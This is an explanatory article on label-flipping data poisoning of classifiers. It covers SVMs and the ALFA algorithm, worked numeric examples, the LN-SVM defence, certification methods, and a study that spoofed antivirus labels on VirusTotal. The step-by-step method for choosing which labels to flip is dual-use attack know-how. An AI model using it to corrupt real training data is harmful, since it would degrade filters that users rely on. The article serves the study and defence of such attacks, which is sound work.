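# Label-flipping attacks on training data: how they work, how influence functions guide them, and how they are defended against

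## Training labels and the attacker who can change them

In a label-flipping attack, the attacker changes the labels, or answers, attached to some of a machine-learning system's training examples but leaves the examples themselves alone, so that the victim trains a faulty model. The attack is a form of data poisoning, which covers any corruption of training data meant to spoil the resulting model. The *label flipping* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) likewise covers poisoning by an adversary who is "restricted to changing the training labels". The entry comes from the report *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025).

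Most of the research concerns classifiers, programs that sort inputs into classes such as spam and legitimate mail. The harm from a given set of flipped labels depends on how training turns labels into a decision rule.

### How labels become a decision rule

In supervised training a program receives n examples z = (x, y). The input x is a list of numbers, for instance the word counts of an email, and the label y is the right answer for it. With two classes it is convenient to write the labels as +1 and −1. The classifier computes a score f(x) and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. A loss function measures how badly a score fits a label, and three of them recur in this field:

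- squared loss: (y − f(x))²
- logistic loss: log(1 + exp(−y·f(x)))
- hinge loss: max(0, 1 − y·f(x))

The hinge, logistic and squared losses depend only on the product y·f(x), which is positive when the prediction is right. (For labels of ±1, the squared loss equals (1 − y·f(x))².) Flipping the label reverses the product's sign. If a classifier gets a point right with y·f(x) = 3, the flip raises the hinge loss from 0 to 4, the logistic loss from about 0.05 to about 3.05, and the squared loss from 4 to 16. The increase is larger when the classifier was more confident.

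Training picks the f that makes the total loss small, usually with a second term added:

minimise Σ loss(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λ‖f‖²

The second term, the regularisation, grows with the steepness or complexity of f, so a positive λ keeps the program from fitting its rule to every oddity in the data. Some authors weight the losses instead, which is equivalent.

A support vector machine (SVM) combines the hinge loss with this kind of regularisation. In the notation of Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, the score is f(x) = w·x + b, and training minimises γΣξᵢ + ½‖w‖², where ξᵢ is the hinge loss of point i. Inputs with a score of exactly +1 or −1 lie at a distance of 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, so a small ‖w‖ means a wide margin between the classes. The ξᵢ terms penalise points that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary. Points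 well beyond the margin on the correct side have no loss, and deleting them would not move the boundary. If an attacker flips the label of one of these points, however, it lies far on the wrong side and has a large loss, so retraining shifts the boundary.

A straight boundary is often too crude, so an SVM can use a kernel to produce a curved one. A kernel is a similarity function K(x, x′) that acts as an inner product in a richer space. The score becomes f(x) = Σ αᵢK(x, xᵢ) + b, where each αᵢ has the sign of xᵢ's label. The common RBF kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), decreases with distance, so nearby training points contribute most to the score, and flipping a label mainly affects the scores of points near it.

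### Four points and two flips

The attacker's choice of which labels to flip matters as much as the number flipped, as a small example shows. Four training points lie at x = −2, −1, 1 and 2, with labels −1, −1, 1 and 1. We fit a line through the origin, f(x) = wx, using squared loss. The best slope is w = Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ² = 6/10 = 0.6, and f(x) has the correct sign at all four points. An attacker then flips two labels.

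| Labels flipped | Slope | Predictions reversed | Squared loss after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | None | 0.4 |
| The two inner ones | 0.2 | None | 3.6 |
| One inner, one outer | 0 | No prediction (score 0 everywhere) | 4.0 |
| The two outer ones | −0.2 | All four | 3.6 |

Each flip lowers the sum Σxᵢyᵢ by 2|xᵢ|, so flipping an outer label has twice the effect of flipping an inner one. No single flip reverses the classifier here. Exactly one of the six possible pairs of flips does, so a person who mislabelled two points at random would reverse it one time in six.

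The harmless pair of flips and the ruinous pair leave the same training loss, as the last column shows, so a defender cannot tell them apart by how well the model fits. Regularisation with λ = 10 shrinks the slope to 0.3 on clean data and −0.1 after the outer flips, but every prediction after those flips is still backwards. The problem is not specific to the squared loss, since the hinge loss without regularisation gives a slope of 0.5 after the inner flips and −0.5 after the outer ones.

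*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) uses least squares for classification because each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the inputs. This property also makes the example easy to work by hand.

### What the attacker can change, know and want

The attacker picks a flip indicator sᵢ for every training example, 1 to flip the label and 0 to leave it alone, and the victim trains on the labels yᵢ(1 − 2sᵢ). The flip budget r is the maximum number of flips. Xiao and colleagues allow each flip to have its own weight and cap the total weight, which suits cases where some labels are harder or riskier to reach than others. In their experiments all the weights are equal, so the cap is a limit on the number of flips.

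Researchers usually assume that the attacker knows a great deal. In the setting Rosenfeld and colleagues describe, the attacker knows the learning algorithm perfectly, typically has the training set, and in some cases has the test set too. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) give the standard justification in *The security of machine learning*, where they explain that security researchers prefer to overestimate an attacker. That is the right way to err when judging a defence, but it means that attack results give only an upper limit on the damage a real outsider with the same budget and method would do. Barreno and colleagues also point out that in some settings the attacker cannot choose labels at all, for example when the defender labels the training data carefully by hand.

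Attackers' aims differ in two ways. An attacker may want the filter to let harmful inputs through (false negatives) or to block harmless ones (false positives). Barreno and colleagues class the first as violations of integrity and the second as violations of availability. The attack may also be indiscriminate, raising the error over all test inputs, or targeted at a chosen input or group of inputs. Xiao and colleagues study indiscriminate attacks. Rosenfeld and colleagues defend against a severe form of targeted attack, in which the attacker may use the full budget of label flips separately against each test input. A classifier can keep nearly all of its average accuracy while misclassifying the one loan application or email the attacker cares about, so a guarantee about average accuracy does not protect against a targeted attack.

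### Flips, honest mistakes and other kinds of poisoning

Real training sets contain wrong labels, and learning algorithms tolerate them well. If each label is flipped at random, independently of the others, with probability η, a rule with true error rate e disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of η + (1 − 2η)e. With η = 0.2, a rule with 5% true error disagrees with 23% of the labels, and a rule with 15% true error disagrees with 29%. The more accurate rule still disagrees with fewer labels, as long as η is below one half and there is enough data. In *Learning from Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1987) gave an efficient algorithm that learns one important class of logical formulas at any noise rate below one half.

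In *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, Diochnos (2026) distinguishes an attack from noise on the grounds that the attacker has a budget in advance and selects the points. The selection is the dangerous part. Diochnos shows that when the points are chosen at random and the adversary decides only whether to flip each one, learning needs no more data than it does under purely random flips, provided that one of the candidate rules is perfect. For example, a rival rule that is wrong on 4% of inputs differs from the perfect rule only on that 4%. Random selection exposes less than half of it to tampering, so the perfect rule still fits the data better. An attacker who selects the points can put every flip inside the 4%, and flipping little more than 2% of the data makes the rival fit better. Learning theorists call corruption of a subset that the adversary picks "nasty" noise,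 and *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) compares it with corruption of a random subset.

Clean-label attacks are poisoning attacks closely related to label flipping. They alter inputs slightly and leave the labels looking correct. The survey by Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, describes versions for images, in which the altered picture still looks like what its label says. A person checking the data would accept such a picture, but would notice a flipped label if they inspected that example and knew the right answer. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that the two attacks are equivalent in theory, since both create a mismatch between an image's features and its label. That argument seems hasty, because their guarantee holds the inputs fixed and counts changed labels, while a clean-label attack changes the inputs.

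A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input carries a chosen trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a picture. As Goldblum and colleagues note, the attacker therefore needs access to both the training data and, later, the input. A label-flipping attack needs no trigger and makes the model misclassify the victim's own unaltered inputs.

### How outsiders come to control labels

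Label flipping is a threat because labels are expensive and the cheap ones come from outsiders, who can't all be trusted. The oldest example is the button that reports an email as spam. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, observe that spam classification relies on labels from users. Xiao and colleagues describe an adversary who flags legitimate mail as spam while the provider is gathering training data, so that the resulting filter blocks legitimate mail. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe the reverse, in which someone marks spam as legitimate so that the filter lets a particular message through. They also describe a variant for online shops, in which someone reports real product reviews as fake.

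Paid crowd workers can also change labels. Koh and Liang describe crowdsourced labels as often noisy and possibly falsified on purpose, and note that in many applications nobody can review all of the training data by hand. Federated learning, where many users' devices train a shared model together, is even more exposed. Goldblum and colleagues point out that each participant fully controls the data and labels on their own device, though these are only a small part of the whole training set.

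Malware detectors are often trained on labels from other software, because labelling apps by hand is prohibitively expensive, as *Mitigating Emergent Malware Label Noise in DNN-Based Android Malware Detection* (2025) explains. Developers use the results of antivirus engines from services such as VirusTotal, which scans each submitted file with dozens of engines. These labels contain accidental errors because the engines miss new malware. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) tested whether an outsider could cause errors deliberately. They added to harmless Android apps a small artefact that antivirus engines associate with known malware but that does nothing when the app runs. They uploaded 160 of the altered apps, and VirusTotal reported every one as malicious, with an average of 13 of 62 engines flagging each app. As a control, they submitted 20,284 apps that they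 had unpacked and rebuilt without the artefact, and no engine flagged any.

Lan and colleagues then simulated the effect of such labels on classifiers trained on about 40,000 apps. The effect of a 1% share of spoofed apps varied widely by model. With detection of real malware held at 95%, the false alarm rate rose from 2.1% to 2.8% for a neural network, from 1.7% to 2.2% for a linear SVM, and from 0.6% to 0.7% for boosted decision trees. At a 10% share, the rates were 11.1%, 6.0% and 1.4%. The paper's description of a 1% share as denial of service therefore fits the weakest of the models in the strictest settings better than it fits the rest. The targeted attack needed far fewer spoofed labels. Spoofing the labels on 0.015% of the training data, just five apps in some configurations, was enough to make a classifier label one chosen harmless app as malware.

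Lan and colleagues distinguish their method from a pure label flip because the attacker alters the file and changes the label only indirectly. In the indiscriminate attack, though, the programs that turn apps into numbers ignore the inserted artefact, so the learning algorithm receives unchanged inputs with reversed labels, just as in a pure label flip. The targeted attack does change the inputs. The method can only change labels from harmless to malicious, and this limit is probably typical. A real outsider can seldom flip any label at will, as the attacker in a mathematical model can.

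### The subject before 2011

The earliest work was theoretical: Leslie Valiant proposed a model of learning from maliciously corrupted examples in 1985, and Kearns and Li (1988) analyzed it in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. Their adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the state of the learning algorithm. Each example has a probability η of being open to corruption, in which case the adversary can replace both its input and its label. Kearns and Li proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error below ε once η reaches ε/(1 + ε).

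Suppose two candidate rules disagree only on inputs that make up a share ε of the data. Honest examples of those inputs then make up (1 − η)ε of what the learner sees. The adversary uses its share η to add the same inputs with the opposite labels. When η = (1 − η)ε, or η = ε/(1 + ε), the data look identical whichever rule is true. For a target error of 10%, the limit on the adversary's share is about 9.1%, whereas a learner can tolerate random label errors at any rate below 50%. An attacker who can flip labels at chosen points needs even fewer corrupted examples, because each flip removes a correct label as well as adding a wrong one. In the same model, *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) gives an algorithm that lets the trained predictor make random choices, which brings its error arbitrarily close to half the best that deterministic predictors can achieve.

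Practical interest came from spam filtering. In a 2004 technical report, summarised in Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. In two tests, the share of caught messages that were actually spam fell from 84% to 67% and from 94% to 84%. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues published the first version of their taxonomy, which separates "causative" attacks, which act on training, from "exploratory" attacks, which only probe a finished model.

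Two years later, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, made the widely used filter SpamBayes useless with 101 attack emails in a training set of 10,000. The emails contained a whole dictionary of ordinary words. After training on them as spam, the filter treated ordinary words as signs of spam and so classified legitimate mail as spam too. The 1% share of messages somewhat understates how much data the attacker added, because the emails were enormous. At 2% of the messages, attack emails using the larger of two word lists contained over six times as many words as all the original mail. The attack did not flip any labels, since the emails really were spam and the victim labelled them correctly. Nelson and colleagues remarked that attack emails labelled as legitimate could do more.

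Earlier work left open what an attacker could do by changing only labels. Xiao and colleagues introduced ALFA, an algorithm that chooses which labels to flip within a budget and aims to raise an SVM's error as much as possible. Koh and Liang applied influence functions to modern models. An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example had slightly more weight. The attack they demonstrated with it changes images, not labels, and they say they had not tested the extension to discrete data. Rosenfeld and colleagues later used the label version of that extension. They also introduced a classifier that gives a certificate with each prediction, which proves that the prediction would stay the same under any r label flips.

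## How an attacker chooses which labels to flip in a support vector machine

*Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011), published a year before ALFA, proposed both a label-flipping attack on SVMs and a defence. The attacker makes many informed guesses about which labels to flip, trains an SVM on each resulting dataset, and keeps the set of flips that gives the highest test error. ALFA replaces most of this guessing with an optimisation that accounts for the victim's retraining.

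### Informed guessing

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, explain how the 2011 attack draws candidate labels to flip. The attacker first trains an SVM on the correct labels. The attacker then assigns a high flip probability to points that this SVM classifies reliably, well beyond the margin, and a low one to points on the margin or on the wrong side, because a reliably classified point incurs a large loss once its label is wrong.

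Flips in different places can also cancel out, with one pulling the boundary clockwise and another pulling it back. To avoid this, the attack draws a second boundary at random and favours flipping points that this boundary classifies correctly. After the flips, the random boundary misclassifies all of these points, so together they push the SVM towards the same boundary with its two classes swapped. The attack tries other directions of rotation by drawing new random boundaries.

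The attacker has to train an SVM for each candidate set of flips, and the result depends on which sets are randomly drawn. The method's advantage over a simple ranking of points is that it measures the combined effect of the flips after retraining.

### The LN-SVM defence and its assumption

The defence, LN-SVM (short for label-noise-robust SVM), changes how much weight the SVM can put on single training points. One way to train an SVM is to solve its dual problem, which gives each training point a weight aᵢ between 0 and γ. This weight is the size of the coefficient αᵢ in the kernel form of the score. Training then minimises

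½ Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ yᵢyⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) − Σᵢ aᵢ

subject to the two classes having equal total weight. The points with positive weight are the support vectors, and they alone determine the boundary.

The labels enter the double sum only as products yᵢyⱼ. Biggio and colleagues assume that each label is wrong with probability μ, independently of the others, and replace each product with its average under that assumption. For two different points, the average is (1 − 2μ)² times the product of the recorded labels. A point paired with itself gives +1 whatever its label. The correction therefore multiplies every off-diagonal entry of the kernel matrix by (1 − 2μ)², which is 0.49 for μ = 0.15, and leaves the diagonal unchanged.

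This gives more importance to the diagonal terms, aᵢ²K(xᵢ, xᵢ). Because the weights in them are squared, two similar points with half the weight each incur only half the penalty of one point with all of it. Training therefore spreads the weight out. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues, 2020) notes that each training point becomes more likely to be a support vector. Spreading the weight is a sensible precaution against scattered errors, because a wrong label among many right ones is then less likely to dominate its neighbourhood.

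LN-SVM assumes that all labels are equally likely to be flipped and that flips are independent, but neither holds when an attacker chooses the flips. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, object that nothing guarantees these conditions in practice. Suppose an attacker flips the labels of two neighbouring points of the same class. The product of their labels is still +1, so the two continue to reinforce each other, while their products with unflipped neighbours of that class change from +1 to −1. LN-SVM shrinks the matrix entries for all these pairs by the same factor, so it cannot distinguish a group of flips that work together from the unflipped points around it.

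Xiao and colleagues adapted ALFA to attack LN-SVM and reported, without giving figures, that LN-SVM withstood random label noise but "still greatly suffers from ALFA". Weerasinghe and colleagues later measured LN-SVM under ALFA on six data sets, averaging the error over flip rates from 0 to 30%. On five of them, LN-SVM's error was 2.3 to 4.7 percentage points higher than that of an SVM with no defence. On the sixth, a simulated radio-surveillance task, LN-SVM reduced the error from 41.2% to 33.4%.

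These figures are weaker evidence against the independence assumption than they look, because LN-SVM also did worse than the plain SVM under random flips on all six data sets. This may be partly because the experiments kept μ at 0.15 whatever the real flip rate. Bal and colleagues did match LN-SVM's noise setting to the true share of flips, in a test on artificial two-dimensional data where the attacker followed a simple pattern, flipping points far from the boundary. LN-SVM still gained almost nothing. For one choice of kernel settings, its final accuracy was below the plain SVM's at flip rates of 5, 10, 20 and 25%, and 0.6 points above it at 15%.

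### The attacker's problem has two levels

Xiao and colleagues began by writing down exactly what an attacker wants. With equal costs for all flips, the problem is:

maximise over s: Σ loss(y, f′(x)), summed over the test set

where f′ minimises γ Σ loss(yᵢ(1 − 2sᵢ), f(xᵢ)) + ‖f‖², summed over the training set

and Σ sᵢ ≤ r, with each sᵢ equal to 0 or 1.

Choosing which labels to flip is a bilevel problem, an optimisation whose objective depends on the solution of another one. The attacker controls only the flip indicators s. The victim then trains a classifier f′ on the flipped labels, and the attacker's success depends on f′.

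The victim minimises a loss at one level of the problem, and the attacker maximises a loss at the other. Each flip changes the classifier, and so changes how much every other flip would help the attacker. A greedy attacker who ranks points once, using the current classifier, ignores these changes. As Xiao and colleagues point out, finding the best set of flips would in principle require retraining for every combination and comparing the results. They tried this for 20 flips among 300 training examples, which allows more than 7 × 10³⁰ combinations, and stopped the program after a month on a 12-core workstation. A machine that tested a billion combinations a second would need more than 200 trillion years to test them all. A more efficient search may not avoid the difficulty, because even the simplest linear bilevel problems are strongly NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all of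 them efficiently.

Exact solutions exist for small cases. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) use the fact that SVM training is a convex problem, so a fixed set of equations and inequalities identifies its solution. They replace the inner optimisation with these conditions, which leaves a single-level problem. This problem still contains products of unknowns, such as a label times a weight, but because each label takes only two values, extra variables and linear constraints can represent these products exactly. The result is a mixed-integer linear programme, a standard type of problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers.

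One version of the method finds the worst flips for a single test point. Another finds the set of flips that changes the most predictions across a test set, which is very close to the problem in the 2012 paper. The method uses three yes-or-no variables for each labelled example, and its running time is exponential in the worst case. Most of the experiments used only ten labelled examples per class. The method was designed to prove that predictions are safe, and it is too slow for an attacker with hundreds of labels to choose from.

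Choosing which labels to flip is easy when the SVM has no constant b and the maximum weight γ is so small that no training point can reach a score of 1 under any labelling. Every point then lies inside the margin and gets weight γ, whatever the labels are. The score of a test input x is γ Σ yᵢK(x, xᵢ), so flipping a label reverses the sign of one term and leaves the others unchanged. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) proves that for such an SVM the greedy method is optimal against a single prediction. The attacker sorts the terms that support the prediction and flips the labels of the largest ones until the sign of the score changes. The problem is harder in an ordinary SVM because flips also change the weights, so sorting once is not enough.

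### A simpler goal for the attacker

ALFA replaces the bilevel problem with one that has a single objective. Let f₀ be the classifier trained on the correct labels, S′ the training set after the flips, and f′ the classifier trained on S′. For any classifier f, write

g(S′, f) = γ Σ loss(yᵢ′, f(xᵢ)) + ‖f‖²

where yᵢ′ is the label of point i in S′. This is the quantity the victim minimises when training on the flipped data. The attacker now looks for the flips that

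minimise g(S′, f′) − g(S′, f₀).

The second term is large when the flipped labels have a high loss under the clean classifier f₀, as they do when the attacker flips points that f₀ classified with confidence. The first term is small when the retrained classifier can fit the flipped labels with a reasonably simple boundary. A good set of flips meets both conditions. A single flipped label in the middle of a dense class has a high loss under f₀, but the victim's retrained SVM usually misclassifies that point and leaves the boundary where it was.

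The difference can never be positive, because f′ by definition minimises g on S′. Its size is the amount by which the victim improves the training objective by moving from the correct classifier, f₀, to f′. ALFA looks for the labels that make this improvement as large as possible. This plausibly leads to a high test error, but it is not the same goal as maximising test error.

The victim chooses f′ to make g(S′, f′) small, and the attacker now wants the same term to be small. This removes the conflict that made the original problem hard, so a single minimisation over both the flips and the classifier can replace the two levels.

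### Two copies of every point

Xiao and colleagues double the data set to include the choice of labels in the formula. Each training point appears once with its original label and once with the opposite label, and the attacker selects exactly one of the two copies. The variable sᵢ is 0 if the attacker selects the original copy of point i and 1 if the attacker selects the flipped copy.

Every point then has four hinge losses. Under the clean classifier, let ξᵢ⁰ be the loss of the original copy and ξᵢ¹ the loss of the flipped copy. Under the new classifier, call the corresponding losses εᵢ⁰ and εᵢ¹. The ξ values never change, because the attacker trains the clean classifier once at the start. Dropping the constant ‖f₀‖² and using the SVM's own form of the regularisation gives

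minimise γ Σ [(1 − sᵢ)(εᵢ⁰ − ξᵢ⁰) + sᵢ(εᵢ¹ − ξᵢ¹)] + ½‖w‖²

over the flips s and the new classifier's w and b, with at most r flips.

The problem is still hard to solve in one step because each sᵢ must be 0 or 1, so ALFA allows any value from 0 to 1 and alternates between two easier problems.

The retraining step holds the flips fixed, which makes the ξ terms constant, and minimises γ Σ [(1 − sᵢ)εᵢ⁰ + sᵢεᵢ¹] + ½‖w‖². This is a quadratic programme, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, and standard software solves it reliably. When every sᵢ is 0 or 1, it is the same problem the victim will solve when training on the flipped labels.

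When the attacker holds the classifier fixed, all the losses are known numbers and the objective is linear in s, so the attacker can choose which labels to flip by solving a linear programme.

The two steps minimise the same objective over different variables, so neither can raise it. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, the alternation typically converged within five to ten rounds. The whole computation took about three seconds for 300 training examples, a problem size at which exhaustive search had been impractical.

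### The linear programme is a sort

With equal costs, the second step needs no special software. Collect the terms that contain sᵢ, and the attacker's task is to pick at most r points with the highest positive values of

dᵢ = (ξᵢ¹ − ξᵢ⁰) − (εᵢ¹ − εᵢ⁰).

The first bracket is the increase in loss from flipping label i under the clean classifier, and the second is the increase under the retrained classifier. A point ranks high if flipping its label adds a lot of loss before retraining and much less afterwards.

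Apart from ties, the sort makes every sᵢ exactly 0 or 1. Allowing fractions therefore does not weaken the attack when every flip uses the same amount of the budget, and any gap between ALFA's result and the true optimum comes from another part of the method. If flips use different amounts, the attacker sorts by dᵢ divided by the amount each flip uses, and at most one label gets a fractional value, where the budget runs out.

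The algorithm has no retrained classifier in the first pass, so it sets all the ε values to zero and ranks the points by ξᵢ¹ − ξᵢ⁰ alone. Let mᵢ = yᵢf₀(xᵢ), which is positive when the clean classifier is right about point i and grows with the distance from the boundary. For the hinge loss,

ξᵢ¹ − ξᵢ⁰ = max(0, 1 + mᵢ) − max(0, 1 − mᵢ).

This equals 2mᵢ when mᵢ is between −1 and 1, and 1 + mᵢ when mᵢ is above 1. It always rises with mᵢ, so the first pass selects the r correctly classified points furthest from the boundary. A simple strategy that Xiao and colleagues use for comparison is almost the same, except that a malicious labeller flips the points furthest from the boundary whether or not they are correctly classified.

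From the second pass on, the ranking takes into account how retraining changed the victim's classifier. Let mᵢ′ = yᵢf′(xᵢ), where f′ is the retrained classifier. For a point that both classifiers place beyond the margin on the correct side, dᵢ simplifies to mᵢ − mᵢ′, the drop in its score. If flipping a distant point's label did not move the boundary, that point's score has not fallen, and the point drops to the bottom of the list. Points whose scores fell a lot move up, including points whose labels the attacker has not yet flipped.

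### Ten points and two flips

To illustrate the passes, suppose an attacker may flip two of the labels on ten training points in a plane. The model is a linear SVM with γ = 1 and no constant b, so its boundary passes through the origin. Without b, a point at (−1, 0) with label −1 has the same effect on w as a point at (1, 0) with label +1, so we can write every point as if its label were +1. Point A is at (3, 0), six ordinary points are at (1, 0), and points B, C and D are at (0, 4), (0, 3) and (0, 2). Training on the correct labels gives w = (1, 0.5), which classifies all ten points correctly.

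The scores under the clean classifier are 3 for A, 2 for B, 1.5 for C, and 1 for D and each of the six ordinary points. The first pass therefore flips A and B.

| Pass | Labels flipped | w after retraining | Points now misclassified | Gain to the victim from leaving f₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | (1, 0.33) | None | 0.40 |
| 2 | B and D | (1, −0.25) | B, C and D | 2.84 |
| 3 | B and C | (1, −0.33) | B, C and D | 3.90 |
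| 4 | B and C | (1, −0.33) | B, C and D | 3.90 |

The first pass does not change the test results. Six ordinary points outweigh A, so the first component of w stays at 1 and flipping A has no effect. Flipping B weakens the vertical component of w but does not reverse it. The second ranking reflects this change, with dᵢ = 0 for A and the ordinary points, 0.5 for C, and 0.67 for B and D. The attacker drops A and flips B and D, which reverses the vertical component. In the third pass C overtakes D. The fourth ranking returns the same two points as the third, so the algorithm stops.

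Of the 45 possible pairs of flips, only the three pairs drawn from B, C and D cause errors on these ten points. ALFA starts from a pair that causes no errors and finds one of the pairs that do after retraining only three times.

### What the shortcut gives up

The original problem measures loss on a test set, whereas ALFA measures it on the training inputs. This suits an attacker who has no access to the test set, and it works well if the training data represent the test data. The risk that the chosen flips barely affect test loss is greatest with a flexible kernel. An RBF classifier with a narrow kernel can fit a flipped point by changing its predictions only in a small region around that point, which lowers the training loss but leaves nearly all test inputs unaffected. The ½‖w‖² term favours flips that a smoother boundary can fit, which reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

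Even on the training set, ALFA's objective is only a surrogate for the number of errors. Misclassifying a point with an unflipped label helps an attacker who wants as many errors as possible, but it counts against the attack in ALFA's objective because it raises the loss on S′. In the ten-point example, this happens with D, which is misclassified in the final result but still has its correct label. Flipping C and D gives the same classifier as flipping B and C, w = (1, −0.33), but the victim's gain is 1.90 for C and D and 3.90 for B and C. The objective is better for flips of points that the clean classifier classified with a wide margin, whether or not those flips do more harm.

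Finally, the alternation can stop at a poor solution. Each step is optimal given the result of the other, but the two together may not be. Suppose we add a second point beside A and two more ordinary points at (1, 0). The first pass now flips A and the point beside it. The eight ordinary points outweigh these two, so retraining gives back the clean classifier exactly. Every dᵢ is then zero and the ranking can't guide the next flips, although flipping B and C would still reverse three predictions. Xiao and colleagues therefore call their flips "near-optimal" and give no bound on how far they may be from the best ones. Their exhaustive search would have allowed this comparison for one case, but it did not finish.

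The attacker also needs the training data, the kernel and the value of γ to run ALFA as described. Without them, the retraining step would predict how a classifier different from the victim's responds to the flipped labels.

### Other ways to rank and search

Bal and colleagues' rule for choosing points goes against ALFA's first pass. They argue that flips far from the boundary are easy to spot, and that an attacker would do better to target the support vectors. In the simulated attacks they use to train their defence, the attacker flips a random selection of the points with the largest dual weights aᵢ.

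A large dual weight shows that a point matters with its present label, but an attacker needs to know the effect of flipping that label. A flip amounts to removing a correct example and adding a wrong one, and the dual weight reflects only the removal. A point far beyond the margin has a weight of zero, but if the attacker flips its label and the retrained SVM cannot fit the new label, its weight rises to the maximum, γ. Training already produces the dual weights, so obtaining them takes little extra computation, and Bal and colleagues update them after every round. If an attacker uses the weights to rank flips only once, the ranking misses the points that ALFA considers first.

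Xiao, Biggio and colleagues restate ALFA for equal costs and compare it with three other searches:

- The first treats the labels as continuous numbers. It computes how the SVM's solution would respond to a small change in each label, moves all the labels in the direction that most increases the loss on the original data, and periodically converts the largest changes into real flips.
- The second revises the 2011 method. It draws candidates in the same way but keeps the set that tilts the boundary furthest from its original angle, so the attacker no longer has to measure test error for each candidate.
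- The third, called correlated clusters, starts from single flips and grows them into sets by trying random additions and removals, retraining each time and keeping the changes that cause the most errors on the original labels.

The continuous method and correlated clusters directly target the retrained classifier's performance on the correct labels, which ALFA's objective only approximates. On artificial two-dimensional data, the continuous and tilting methods both did more damage than ALFA when the true boundary was straight, but not when it was curved. Correlated clusters caused the highest error of all the attacks when the SVM's kernel suited the shape of the data, but took much longer to compute. ALFA therefore did not find the most damaging flips in those tests, and an SVM that survives ALFA may still fail against a longer search.

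## How much damage chosen flips do

Xiao and colleagues compared ALFA with random flipping and two other simple attacks, all with the same flip budget. Nearest-first flipping changes the labels of the points closest to the clean classifier's boundary, as a careless labeller might, and furthest-first flipping changes the labels of the most distant points. The test sets held equal numbers of both classes, so an error of 50% is no better than guessing. The attacker knew every training input and its correct label, as did the attackers in nearly all the later work.

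### Twenty flips among a hundred points

The first experiments used artificial points in a plane, whose true classes were separated by a straight line or a parabola. Xiao and colleagues trained each SVM on 100 points, 20 of them with flipped labels, and measured its error on 800 correctly labelled test points.

| True boundary | Kernel | No flips | Random | Nearest first | Furthest first | ALFA |
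|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Linear | 1.8% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 9.5% | 21.8% |
| Straight | RBF | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 26.5% | 32.4% |
| Parabolic | Linear | 23.5% | 28.8% | 29.2% | 40.5% | 48.0% |
| Parabolic | RBF | 5.1% | 9.4% | 10.1% | 12.9% | 40.8% |

If a perfect rule exists and the victim picks the rule with the fewest training mistakes, the attacker must flip at least half of the labels on which the perfect rule and a rival disagree before the victim could choose the rival. Twenty flips among 100 points can therefore cause errors on at most 40% of them. An SVM minimises hinge loss instead of the number of mistakes, so its error rate can exceed 40%. The RBF classifier's error rate was slightly above that limit on the parabolic pattern.

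ALFA's gain from predicting the victim's retraining is clearest in the same row, where furthest-first flipping, which ignores retraining, raised the error only to 12.9%. On the straight pattern with an RBF kernel, the two methods were much closer, at 26.5% and 32.4%.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that random flips hardly change the error, and that learning algorithms designed for random noise may therefore give a false sense of security. Random flips did have little effect when the boundary was straight, but when it was parabolic, they nearly doubled the RBF classifier's error and added five points to the linear classifier's.

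### Ten real data sets

The second set of experiments used ten benchmark data sets, among them census records (a9a), positions from a board game (connect-4) and forest cover types (covtype). Xiao and colleagues drew 200 training points and 800 test points from each, flipped up to 60 labels and averaged the results over 60 repetitions. They also recorded the share of labels that each method had to flip before the error reached 50%, for training sets of 100, 200 and 300 points. These are some of the shares for 200 points:

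| Data set | Linear: random | Linear: furthest first | Linear: ALFA | RBF: random | RBF: furthest first | RBF: ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a9a | 43.7% | 27.1% | 29.8% | 31.5% | 18.8% | 12.0% |
| connect-4 | 40.1% | 24.4% | 27.5% | 18.5% | 8.7% | 5.3% |
| letter | 40.2% | 17.1% | 18.6% | 31.0% | 14.1% | 10.9% |
| dna | 42.5% | 45.8% | 44.2% | 40.9% | 31.6% | 17.0% |
| satimage | 45.4% | 29.8% | 25.5% | 41.8% | 28.7% | 22.3% |
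| covtype | 37.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% | 6.6% | 4.3% | 2.2% |

With an RBF kernel, ALFA needed the fewest flips on every data set at every size. Furthest-first flipping needed between 1.3 and 2 times as many at 200 points, and random flipping roughly 2 to 3.5 times as many.

With a linear kernel, ALFA needed the fewest flips in 14 of the 30 combinations of data set and training-set size, and tied with furthest-first flipping in 2. These results, from Xiao and colleagues' own figures, contradict their claim that ALFA needed the fewest flips with this kernel too. Furthest-first flipping was best in 12 combinations, including a9a, connect-4 and letter at all three sizes, and its lead on those three data sets grew with the size of the training set. On dna, random flips did best at 100 and 200 points. On average, an attacker facing a linear SVM would therefore have gained little by using ALFA instead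 of furthest-first flipping, which needs one training run and a sort.

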